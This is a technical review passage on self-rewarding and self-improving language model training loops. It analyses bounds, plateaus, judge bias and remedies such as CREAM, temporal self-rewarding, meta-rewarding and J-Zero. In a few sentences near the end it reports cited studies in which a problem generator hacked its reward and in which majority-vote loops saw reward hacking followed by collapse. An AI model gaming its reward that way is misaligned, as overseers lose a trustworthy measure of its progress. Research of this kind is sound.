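Huang and colleagues analyzed a single round of training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the mathematics to repeated rounds. In each round, the current model writes two responses to a prompt, and the reward for each is its log-probability under that model. A variant of DPO then fits the next model to the difference between the two rewards.

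Let $y_T^*(x)$ be the top response of the final model, $\pi_T$, after $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each. Fu and colleagues bound the share of prompts on which the final model is unsure of that response:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)|x)\le1-\delta\big]\lesssim\frac{K+S_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad K=\sqrt{1/c},\quad S_T=\sqrt{\kappa_0\big/(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}$$

$\kappa_0$ is the same quantity as the starting model's coverage coefficient. $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the run assigns to its own top response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest difference in log-probability between a top response and the next most likely response.

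The factor $1/\sqrt n$ means that using four times as many examples per round halves the bound. The term $S_T$ measures the influence of the starting model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$, each extra round divides $S_T$ by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding works because this decay lets repeated rounds overcome a poor start.

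The rounds help less than that reading suggests. The constant $c$ also covers the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The fading term therefore starts no larger than the permanent term, $K$, and removing it completely at most halves the bound. A very uncertain starting model also makes $c$ small, which raises the permanent term.

The proof assumes that training can reach the best policy for each round's objective, that the regularization parameter is at most about $1/\sqrt n$, and that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero throughout. The assumption about $c$ causes little trouble for short answers, but for long ones $c$ can be so small that the bound becomes useless. If the top response has 200 tokens with a typical probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about $7\times10^{-10}$. Then $K$ is about 38,000, and even with 10,000 examples the bound on the probability is far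 above 1.

The most important limit is the reward. Fu and colleagues reward the model for being confident, whereas Yuan and colleagues prompt it for a verdict. In the earlier puzzle, the correct solution has a probability of 10%. If one tempting wrong answer has 40% and five others have 10% each, the ideal update with a KL coefficient of 1 squares every probability and rescales them to sum to one. The tempting answer rises to 73% after one round and 98% after two, while the correct one falls to 4.5% and then 0.4%. By the theorem's standard this is a success, because the model is now sure of its top response. A judge that checked the arithmetic would instead have raised the probability of the correct solution.

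The two rewards also tend to have opposite length biases. Every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so Fu and colleagues' reward favors short responses, while responses in the original self-rewarding loop more than doubled in length. Fu and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to that loop, although they cite its early gains and later slowdown as agreeing with their theory.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested a similar confidence reward, the average log-probability per token. They trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, the model's greedy answer stayed right or wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong. They also prove that rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of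 its own answers drives it toward its initial majority answer, if the majority doesn't change during training. They don't analyze prompted self-rewarding.

According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), confidence can still be a useful reward if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of the probability and its confidence tracks correctness on the task. A prompted judge also needs the model to give good solutions that share, but the judge's verdicts, rather than the model's confidence, must track correctness. Those verdicts may be right even when the model's most frequent answer is wrong.

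### Does self-training need new information?

In their position paper *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contain more learnable information than the last. They accept that a model with limited computing power can learn from its own output, but argue that recognizing good responses isn't enough to keep the loop going.

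By learnable information they mean patterns that a model of a given size and computing budget can pick up and reuse. To separate these from noise, they look for the model $P$ that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

$$\min_P\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The length of the best model's own description, $|P|$, measures the learnable patterns. The second term measures what the model can't predict. A thousand copies of one easy puzzle score low on both, while random strings score high only on the second.

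Liu and colleagues argue that a loop can last only if the roles of setting problems and judging answers keep up with the role of solving them, the model's capacity grows, and the system seeks out new material from outside. Their evidence is thin. In a small self-play experiment on coding tasks, the estimated amount of learnable information fluctuated from round to round, and the model got worse at solving problems. They acknowledge that their measure isn't yet widely validated and that not every pattern in the data helps with the task.

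Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. They ran a 15-round loop in which Qwen3-4B-Base wrote its own mathematics problems and treated its majority answer as correct. To measure novelty, they fit a small language model to each round's questions and answers, then checked how much worse it predicted the next round's text. Novelty reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by the end. In a separate experiment, adding selected outside problems to their improved version of the loop raised its average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 53.6 to 55.7.

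These results fit the view that loops run out of new material, but they don't rule out bad judging. The measure tracks unfamiliar text, so nonsense would also score as new. And since the loop rewarded majority answers, performance could have declined because the majority was often wrong.

The puzzle helps show where the two views differ. With a perfect judge and eight attempts, the chance of a correct first attempt rises from 0.1 to 0.57 after one round and to 0.999 after two. The correct solution's surprise, $\log_2(1/p)$, falls from 3.3 bits to 0.8 and then to almost nothing. The model needed no outside facts to improve because it could check the arithmetic, so Huang and colleagues' account explains the gain. But after two rounds, the model has almost nothing left to learn from the puzzle, as Liu and colleagues would expect.

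The sharpening account and Liu and colleagues differ more over what happens when the model writes itself new puzzles. Sharpening predicts further gains on those puzzles if the model sometimes solves them and can check the results. Liu and colleagues would ask whether the new puzzles require any method the old ones didn't. If they don't, the model may keep getting better at its own puzzles without getting better at much else.

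The puzzle could instead be a question about who won an election held after the model's training data ended. If the model again answers correctly 10% of the time, this time by guessing among several plausible candidates, the right name still appears among eight attempts 57% of the time. But the judge can't recognize it, so training on its choices leaves accuracy at about 10%. The new-information view is clearly right here, since only an outside source can help. The system in *SCOPE* (2026) uses such a source. The model reads a document when it sets a task and writes the grading criteria, but has to answer without seeing that document and search for what it needs. The verdicts can then reward facts that the model didn't know when it began.

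## Why do the gains shrink after a few rounds?

Some slowdown is normal even when self-rewarding works well, because a model learns little from problems it already solves. The bound from Fu and colleagues also implies that early rounds help most. But gains often shrink while the model still makes many mistakes.

Researchers have proposed three main causes: the two responses in a pair become too alike, the judge has to choose between responses of nearly equal quality, and the model's different ways of judging contradict each other. Remedies based on each explanation raised scores above those of the ordinary loop. But the tests lasted only two to five rounds, and scores in several of the improved loops were leveling off or falling by the end.

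### What DPO learns from similar responses

DPO learns from the difference between two responses. Let $\hat r=\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l$, the quantity inside the DPO loss, so that the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\hat r)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$, and the reference model doesn't change during training, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\ell=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,(g_w-g_l),\qquad g_w=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x),\quad g_l=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)$$

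Here $g_w$ is the change in parameters that raises the chosen response's probability fastest, and $g_l$ is the same for the rejected response. The factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. At the start of a round, the policy and the reference model are identical, so $\hat r=0$ and this factor is 0.5 for every pair. The similarity of the two responses then affects the update only through $g_w-g_l$.

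If the two responses are nearly the same, so are their gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$, and the difference between them is small. Any opening words the responses share cancel exactly, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and those words contribute equally to both gradients.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, turn this into a bound:

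$$\|g_w-g_l\|\le C\,\|h_w-h_l\|$$

The vectors $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two responses, and $C$ is a finite constant for that pair. The researchers argue that as a model improves, its worst responses catch up with its best, their representations converge, and training collapses. They ran four rounds of the ordinary loop on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o mini score the responses in each pair. The score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank about ninefold, and their representations became more similar.

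The measurement is more convincing than the prediction of collapse. Any two different responses eventually continue the same text with different tokens. At that point, the difference between the two gradients with respect to the model's raw output scores is +1 for the chosen token and −1 for the rejected one, however similar the tokens are in meaning. Optimizers such as AdamW also rescale their updates, so smaller gradients don't always mean smaller steps.

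The preference pairs carry less information about quality with each round. If the chosen response differs from the rejected one only in using "film" instead of "movie", training makes "film" more likely but doesn't improve the answers.

The ninefold figure may also be somewhat inflated, because scores that crowd near the top of a five-point scale leave little room for a gap. Training didn't collapse, as the ordinary loop's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 still rose by 2.4 points in the fourth round.

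### Borrowing responses from past and future models

The remedy is to take the two responses in a pair from different stages of training. One round of temporal self-rewarding works like this:

1. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
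3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses.
4. If the current model scores any of these above its own best response, the highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response instead. DPO then trains the current model on the revised pairs.

Each round of this method takes two DPO runs, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four ordinary rounds. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, graded by GPT-4o. The model scored 8.73% before the first round.

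| Source of the pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model only | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
| Current and past models | 14.35 | 20.96 | 24.75 | 25.73 |
| Current, past and future models | 20.48 | 27.94 | not run | not run |

After four DPO runs each, the full method led the ordinary loop by eight points. It also scored higher on Arena-Hard (14.6 against 8.8) and slightly higher on MT-Bench (5.89 against 5.66). However, the two were matched only on the number of DPO runs. The full method generated 21 responses per prompt in each round. If the ordinary loop generated seven, the full method generated and scored 50% more responses in total.

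The middle row shows that the past model's responses account for nearly three-quarters of the eight-point lead. It also fits the proposed explanation fairly well. In the first round, the past and current models are the same, so the method adds only extra samples and scores close to the ordinary loop. The lead appears in the second round, once the two models differ.

But this version's gains also shrank, from 6.6 points to 3.8 and then 1.0 in its last three rounds. A weak old response is easy to reject, but it may contain mistakes that the current model no longer makes, so the model may learn less and less from avoiding them.

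Results on other models were mixed. Qwen2.5 7B reached a win rate of 34.01% after two rounds of the full method, compared with 21.53% after four ordinary rounds. The lead was only about three points for Llama 3.1 70B, and Llama 3.2 3B barely improved with either method. On Mistral 7B, the second round of the full method lowered the win rate from 32.11% to 30.58%. An ICML 2026 version of *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* adds an experiment with online reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the approach also helped.

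### Forced choices between near-equals

As the quality gap narrows, the judge also makes more mistakes. Suppose its score for each response equals the true quality plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the true gap is 0.9 points, the judge ranks the two responses correctly about 90% of the time. If the gap is 0.1 points, that falls to 56%. By the earlier rule for noisy labels, the signal per label falls from 0.80 to 0.11, so the loop needs about 50 times as many pairs to learn equally well.

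The ordinary self-rewarding loop gives every pair of responses a firm label. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) argues that these overconfident labels cause bias to build up from round to round, especially in small models. Its remedy is to check whether two successive versions of the model rank the same responses in the same order. If the rankings differ a lot, the labels are probably unreliable and training should be more cautious.

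CREAM, which stands for "consistency regularized self-rewarding language model", doesn't use prompted verdicts, because models with about 7 billion parameters gave poor ones. It uses the implicit reward, which comes from the DPO formula and measures how much more likely a response is under the trained model $\pi_t$ than under the initial one $\pi_0$:

$$r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y|x)-\log\pi_0(y|x)$$

The current model writes five responses to each prompt, and the current and previous models each rank them by implicit reward. Five responses make ten pairs. Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, all divided by ten. If they agree on seven pairs, $\tau=(7-3)/10=0.4$. The consistency rate $C$ is the average of $(\tau+1)/2$ over all prompts, which is the average share of pairs on which the rankings agree.

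The best and worst responses form a preference pair as usual, but the loss also includes the same pair reversed:

$$\ell_{\text{CREAM}}=C\,\ell(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\ell(y_l,y_w)$$

Ordinary DPO keeps pushing the implied chance that the chosen response wins toward 100%, but this loss reaches its minimum when that chance equals $C$. With $C=0.73$, training stops widening the gap between the two responses once the chance reaches 73%. Robust DPO, described earlier, does the opposite by subtracting the reversed loss to recover the full strength of a noisy signal.

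CREAM uses one value of $C$ for the whole dataset, so it applies the same caution to near-ties as to clear cases, although the argument for the method is about near-ties. The paper's tables also list both 0.73 and 0.39 as the agreement between the first two models in the run. If training used 0.39, the reversed labels had more weight than the original ones in that round, which makes it hard to credit the early gain to the model's rankings.

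The table gives Llama 3's average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics. The ordinary loop here also ranks responses by implicit reward.

| Loop | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

The lead of 0.7 points after the first round could easily be chance. When the researchers multiplied the ordinary DPO loss by 0.25, the first-round average was 81.29, and when they multiplied it by 0.5, the average was 80.62. Such rescaling should hardly matter with AdamW, the optimizer they used, so those differences are a rough guide to random variation. The 14-point lead after five rounds is far too large to be random variation of this kind.

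Llama 2, a weaker model, started with a score of 49.35. Two ordinary self-rewarding rounds lowered the score to 40.08, while two rounds of CREAM raised it to 50.51, so CREAM mainly prevented a decline. Labels from an external reward model, combined with the tests' correct answers, raised the score to 59.35. Checking whether successive models agree can identify unstable labels, but not errors that both models make.

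These results may not carry over to chat, because most of the training prompts came from the training portions of the same five tests, which have known answers.

### When a model's two judgments disagree

A developer can compare responses with a DPO-trained model by prompting it for a verdict or by calculating its implicit reward. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked whether the two methods agree by running three rounds of the ordinary loop on Mistral 7B with prompted scores. On newly generated pairs, the two methods disagreed 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of the time. On the previous round's training pairs, disagreement fell only from 50.0% to 48.3%.

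These rates are worse than they may sound, because two coins would also disagree half the time. If the two methods are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)=\tfrac12+2\big(a-\tfrac12\big)\big(b-\tfrac12\big)$$

This equals one half only if at least one method has chance accuracy. That method is probably the prompted verdict, whose accuracy on RewardBench was about 50% for Mistral 7B and 60% for the instruction-tuned version. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that some disagreement could arise because the judge has improved since it made its earlier labels, but that is hard to believe of a judge with 50% accuracy.

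Their remedy has two parts. During training, the model compares each pair in both ways, and DPO uses the pair only if the results match. This filter helps if both methods are more accurate than chance. With accuracies of 60% and 70% and independent errors, the methods are right 78% of the time when they agree. If one method is no better than chance, the filter discards half the pairs, and the labels on the rest are no more accurate than the other method's labels were before filtering.

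The other part is a training term that makes the methods agree more often. Let $P$ be the implicit reward's probabilities for the two possible outcomes, and $Q$ the prompted verdict's. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\mathbb{1}[P_{\max}>0.7]\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\bar P)+H(Q)\big)+\mathbb{1}[Q_{\max}>0.7]\big(\mathrm{KL}(P\|\bar Q)+H(P)\big)$$

Each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when that method gives one outcome a probability above 0.7, and 0 otherwise. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and a bar marks probabilities that training treats as a fixed target. The first bracket simplifies to $-\sum Q\log\bar P$, which is lowest when $Q$ puts all its probability on the outcome that is most likely under $P$. So if the implicit reward gives one response a 75% chance of being better, training pushes the prompted verdict toward 100% for that response. This term therefore makes the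 model more certain when judgments conflict, unlike CREAM, which makes it less certain. If the confident method is wrong, training pushes the other method toward the same mistake.

Zhou and colleagues also averaged the verdict over four prompts, covering both orders of the responses, and added a length penalty in the later rounds. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and loop | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
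|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, prompted verdicts | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Mistral 7B, implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 |
| Mistral 7B, external reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |
| Mistral 7B, consistency training | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, prompted verdicts | 23.52 | 26.74 | 24.82 | 24.01 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, consistency training | 22.06 | 28.81 | 34.83 | 35.02 |

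The gains from consistency training are large, and the method beat an external 8-billion-parameter reward model, but it's less clear how much of the gain comes from consistency itself. When the researchers repeated the third round on Mistral 7B without the added loss, the win rate reached 22.69%, and without the filter it reached 22.43%. Both versions started from a model already trained with the full method for two rounds, so this test probably understates the value of each part. Still, a good share of the improvement may come from better prompts for judging and fresh labels at every training step.

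### Higher ceilings or later plateaus?

A remedy could raise the best score a loop ever reaches, or only postpone the point at which it stops improving.

| Remedy and model | Rounds | Ordinary loop | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past and future responses, Llama 3.1 8B | 4 ordinary, 2 with the remedy | Still rising slowly | Still rising |
| Past responses only, Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | Still rising slowly | Nearly flat by round 4, at a higher level |
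| CREAM, Llama 3 | 5 | Peaked in round 1, then fell 12 points | Peaked in round 3, then fell 1 point |
| Consistency training, Mistral 7B | 3 | Peaked in round 1, then returned to its starting level | Still rising |
| Consistency training, Mistral 7B Instruct | 3 | Peaked in round 1, then fell 3 points | Flat in round 3 |

All three remedies raised the highest score within the rounds tested. CREAM also clearly delayed the peak, from the first round to the third, and made the decline after it mild instead of steep. The past-response and Mistral Instruct runs suggest that scores still level off, but at a higher level. Two runs were still rising when testing ended, and it would take more rounds to tell whether they level off too.

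The ordinary loops differ from one another almost as much as the remedies do. One was still improving after four rounds, while another had lost most of its gain by the third. The studies used different models, judges and tests, so a fixed rule such as "stop after three rounds" has little support. No study combined its remedy with the other two. That would be a natural next step because the causes reinforce each other. Similar responses are harder to rank, and unreliable rankings make the judgments less consistent.

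### Does a better judge prevent the decline?

A plateau doesn't necessarily mean that a model judges itself badly. In the temporal study, the researchers replaced the self-judge in the ordinary loop with Auto-J 13B, a separate model trained to evaluate responses. The length-controlled win rate rose to 21.43% by the third round, then fell to 19.59% in the fourth.

Training can collapse even when the reward comes from a program that checks the answers. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on competitive programming, where an automatic grader marked each solution as passing or failing. In one long run of REINFORCE, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. Lin thinks the policy narrowed around a few patterns that earned reward and lost its more general coding ability. Penalties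 on large parameter changes didn't prevent the collapse.

Lin also chained ten shorter runs of 20 steps, each starting where the previous one ended. The 7-billion-parameter model finished at 11.8%. Stopping each run soon after its peak and continuing from the best checkpoint raised the final figure to 22.2%, and switching to GRPO raised it to 20.7%. These experiments didn't use DPO or a language-model judge, so they don't explain the plateaus above, but they show that a falling score alone doesn't prove that a judge has failed.

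The choice of reference model can also matter. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), ordinary DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7% in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. Merging earlier checkpoints into the reference model with learned weights raised the third-round rate to 38.8%, while a simple average of the checkpoints gave 31.6%. Using earlier versions of the model helped here, as it did with the past-model responses above, though three rounds is again a short test.

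Studies of longer runs have mostly covered mathematics and other tasks with definite answers. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which gains stalled or reversed over many rounds of training. One study they cite attributes the plateau to a problem generator that hacked its reward. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern in loops that reward majority answers, with early gains followed by reward hacking and sudden collapse.

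One possible response is to change the practice problems when they stop being useful. *A-RSI* (2026) describes a system that counts how many problems still produce different rewards across attempts, and so still give GRPO a training signal. It treats a set as used up when that number drops while accuracy rises. The system checks accuracy because a model that gets every attempt wrong also produces identical rewards.

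Improvement can last longer in some setups. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) report gains through at least ten rounds. Their judge is a separate reward model that trains alongside the policy.

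## Does training the judge as well keep the improvement going?

The original self-rewarding loop trained the model as a judge only before the first round. Training the judge in every round requires a way to tell good judgments from bad ones. Researchers have tried asking the model which of its own judgments is better, and training the judge on pairs of responses constructed so that the better one is known.

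Both approaches kept scores rising for longer than the loops they were compared with. In the first, though, the judge scored more generously as it trained, and the researchers trained it in only two of the four rounds. The second began with a judge that another team had already trained on millions of preferences.

### One round of meta-rewarding

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues give one model three jobs. It writes responses, judges them, and acts as a meta-judge, which compares two judgments of the same response. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the original loop, which human rankings had filtered. A full round then works like this:

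1. The current model writes seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. It judges every response 11 times on the usual five-point rubric, and the researchers average the scores.
3. The averages, together with a rule about length, determine one preference pair of responses for each prompt.
4. For each prompt, the researchers also pick the response whose 11 scores vary the most. The model compares the judgments of that response two at a time, in both orders.
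5. The results give each judgment an Elo score. The judgments with the highest and lowest scores become the chosen and rejected members of a second preference pair.
6. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pairs.

It makes sense to use the most disputed response in step 4, because comparing 11 judgments that all gave the same score would teach the model little. But the comparisons take a lot of compute. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, or 110 comparisons if each pair is compared in both orders, so 5,000 prompts need up to 550,000 comparisons, more than the 385,000 judgments in step 2.

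The length rule in step 3 treats responses with similar scores as equally good. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the best and worst average scores for a prompt, and $\rho$ a number that sets how wide the tiers are. The chosen response is the shortest one with a score of at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min}$$

and the rejected response is the longest one with a score of at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}$. With a best score of 4.8, a worst score of 3.8 and $\rho=0.4$, the chosen response is the shortest of those scoring 4.4 or more, and the rejected one is the longest of those scoring 4.2 or less. Setting $\rho=0$ turns the rule off.

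The meta-judge has a position bias of its own, so the researchers give more credit for winning from the less favored slot. The credit that judgment $m$ earns against judgment $n$ is

$$B_{mn}=\omega_1\,\mathbb{1}[m\text{ wins when shown first}]+\omega_2\,\mathbb{1}[m\text{ wins when shown second}]$$

Here $\omega_1$ is the share of all wins that went to the second slot, and $\omega_2$ is the share that went to the first. If the first slot wins 70% of the time, a win from there counts for 0.3 and a win from the second slot for 0.7. The Elo scores $\varepsilon$ are the numbers that maximize

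$$\sum_{m,n}B_{mn}\log\sigma(\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n)$$

This again uses the Bradley–Terry model, applied to judgments instead of responses. The meta-judge tended to pick longer judgments, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the chosen judgment was too long.

### Four rounds against self-rewarding

For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran the ordinary self-rewarding loop from the same starting point, with the length rule but no training on judgments. In the table, "before the loop" means after fine-tuning on the judging examples. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

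| Test and loop | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |
| Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | 24.2 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding | 24.2 | 25.1 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.1 |

Meta-rewarding is usually credited with raising the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%. The 22.9% is the original Llama model's score. The researchers got 24.6% in their own test of that model, probably because they used a different prompt template. Fine-tuning on the judging examples produced 3.6 of the 8.5 points gained on Arena-Hard, where the original model scored 20.6%.

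The fairer comparison is with the ordinary self-rewarding loop, which meta-rewarding beat by 3.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 (39.4% against 35.5%). In the last round, meta-rewarding gained 4.0 points and self-rewarding gained 0.6. Both final models averaged about 2,000 characters per response, so length doesn't explain the difference. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, so the lead is suggestive but not decisive.

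Arena-Hard gives weaker support. Meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% (95% confidence interval 26.8% to 31.2%) and self-rewarding at 27.3% (25.3% to 29.5%). The intervals overlap a lot, and self-rewarding was slightly ahead after three rounds. On MT-Bench, meta-rewarding scored 8.29 out of 10 and self-rewarding 8.03, though the original model had already scored 8.12.

The two loops also used the length rule at different strengths. Self-rewarding used $\rho=0$ for three rounds and 0.1 in the fourth, while meta-rewarding used 0.32 in the second and third rounds and 0.4 in the fourth. Both began with a simple cap on the length of chosen responses. Raising $\rho$ to 0.3 in the last round of self-rewarding made little difference, giving a length-controlled win rate of 35.8%. The researchers did not rerun the earlier rounds with matching settings, so some of the lead could still come from the length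 rule.

The self-judge compared well with outside ones. When the researchers had Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, choose the responses in the first round, the win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for meta-rewarding. They suspect that Starling's bias toward long responses explains the lower rate. A similar training method using a reward model trained on human and GPT-4 data reached 38.8%, about the same as meta-rewarding's final result.

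### Did the judge get better?

Wu and colleagues tested the judge in two main ways. In one test, the judge scored seven responses from the original Llama model, and GPT-4 then compared the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. This test is close to what the judge does in the loop. The other test measured how well the judge agreed with human rankings of responses to 190 Open Assistant prompts.

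| Agreement and loop | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4, self-rewarding | 61.7% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| With GPT-4, meta-rewarding | 61.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| With people, self-rewarding | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| With people, meta-rewarding | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

The human test shows little lasting improvement. Agreement fell in the first round, jumped in the second, and ended where it had started. The researchers think the later decline happened because the model's responses no longer resembled the human-written ones in the test. They may be right, since agreement with GPT-4 on model-written responses rose slightly. But by the fourth round, the judge that had trained on its own judgments agreed with GPT-4 no more often than the judge that hadn't.

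It's also hard to connect the gains to the quality of the judge. Each round's model labels the responses for the next round, so the model from round 2 is the judge in round 3. Self-rewarding made its largest gain, 4.5 points, in round 3, when its judge agreed with GPT-4 54.9% of the time. It gained almost nothing in round 4, when its judge agreed 61.1% of the time. If better judging kept the loop going, we would expect a larger gain in round 4 than in round 3.

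These measurements are noisy, and GPT-4 is an imperfect standard. A related test used only 170 pairs, so differences of a few points there could easily be chance. Still, meta-rewarding's largest lead appeared in round 4, two rounds after its judge training ended. The earlier training may have had a delayed benefit, practice at comparing judgments may have improved the responses directly, or the ordinary loop may have done poorly in round 4 by chance. Repeating both loops a few times would help distinguish these explanations, as would adding a third loop with a frozen judge.

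### How the judge became generous

As a side effect, training the judge also strengthened the meta-judge's preference for higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge initially preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. The higher score isn't usually the more accurate one, especially for responses on which the judge itself was divided, so by then the meta-judge was mostly choosing by score instead of accuracy.

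A modest initial preference was enough to start this because the procedure amplifies it. Suppose that six of the 11 judgments give a response 5 points and five give it 4, and that the meta-judge picks the higher score 63% of the time when two scores differ and chooses at random when they tie. On average, a judgment that awards 5 points wins 5.65 of its ten comparisons, and one that awards 4 wins 4.22. The researchers keep only the judgments with the highest and lowest Elo scores, so the chosen judgment tends to be generous and the rejected one harsh. DPO teaches the model to write generous judgments, and the same model serves as the meta-judge in the next round.

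After two rounds of this training, the judge's average score for a fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. With scores so close to the maximum, differences between responses became harder to see. The judge partly offset this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, even though the rubric asks for whole points. Wu and colleagues note that these fractions help separate responses of different quality.

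The meta-judge's position bias also grew. It chose the first judgment in 44% of comparisons at the start and 68% after one round. When the two judgments gave the same score, that share rose from 48% to 88%. The weights, like averaging over both orders, can correct only part of this bias.

The researchers say position bias hindered further improvement in the third round. They trained on response pairs alone in rounds 3 and 4, so the experiment tests two rounds of judge training followed by two of ordinary self-rewarding. It doesn't show that a model can keep improving its judging for four rounds, and the growing biases suggest that this version of the method couldn't have done that. A third level, in which the model judged its meta-judgments, would have the same problem, because the same model would still decide which answer was right.

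### Pairs with a known order

In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs in which one response should be better because of how it was produced. They don't use the judge or any other model to pick the better response, so the labels don't repeat the judge's current preferences.

The method uses three models. A challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The challenger and solver start as copies of the same base model, such as Qwen3-4B-Base, while the judge is a separate reward model. In each round, the researchers train them one after another:

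1. The challenger learns to write tasks on which the solver scores badly. Its reward for a task is roughly 1 minus the solver's average score, with a deduction for repetitive tasks and a penalty for malformed ones.
2. The challenger writes a large pool of tasks, and the researchers keep those on which the solver's scores vary the most. The solver trains on them with GRPO, using the judge's score as the reward.
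3. The judge trains on two kinds of preference pairs from tasks held back for this purpose, in equal numbers.

The first kind is the role-asymmetry pair, in which the challenger and the solver both answer the challenger's task. The solver's answer is used as the chosen response and the challenger's answer as the rejected one, because training has rewarded the solver for good answers and the challenger only for hard questions.

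In the second kind of pair, called subtask amplification, the solver's ordinary answer is the rejected response. To make the better response, the challenger splits the task into three to five simpler parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the answers. For example, the task of planning a family's trip to Paris was split into parts that included transport from New York, hotels, activities and restaurants.

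If the judge were trained only on examples in which the solver beats the challenger, it might rate the solver's current answers as the best possible. The combined answers are meant to be better than what the solver can yet write in one attempt, so that the judge can learn to reward the solver for reaching that level.

This resembles the experiment described earlier in which researchers assumed that a larger Qwen model's response was better than a smaller one's. That experiment trained the policy directly on the response pairs, while J-Zero uses its pairs to train the judge, which can then score any response the solver writes.

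### How often are the labels right?

Chu and colleagues checked the assumption about which response in each pair was better by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two in both orders. They dropped the ties.

Claude agreed with 87.9% of the role-asymmetry labels in the first round. Agreement fell to about 66% over the run but never below 60%. The researchers attribute the decline to the tasks becoming so difficult that neither model answered them well.

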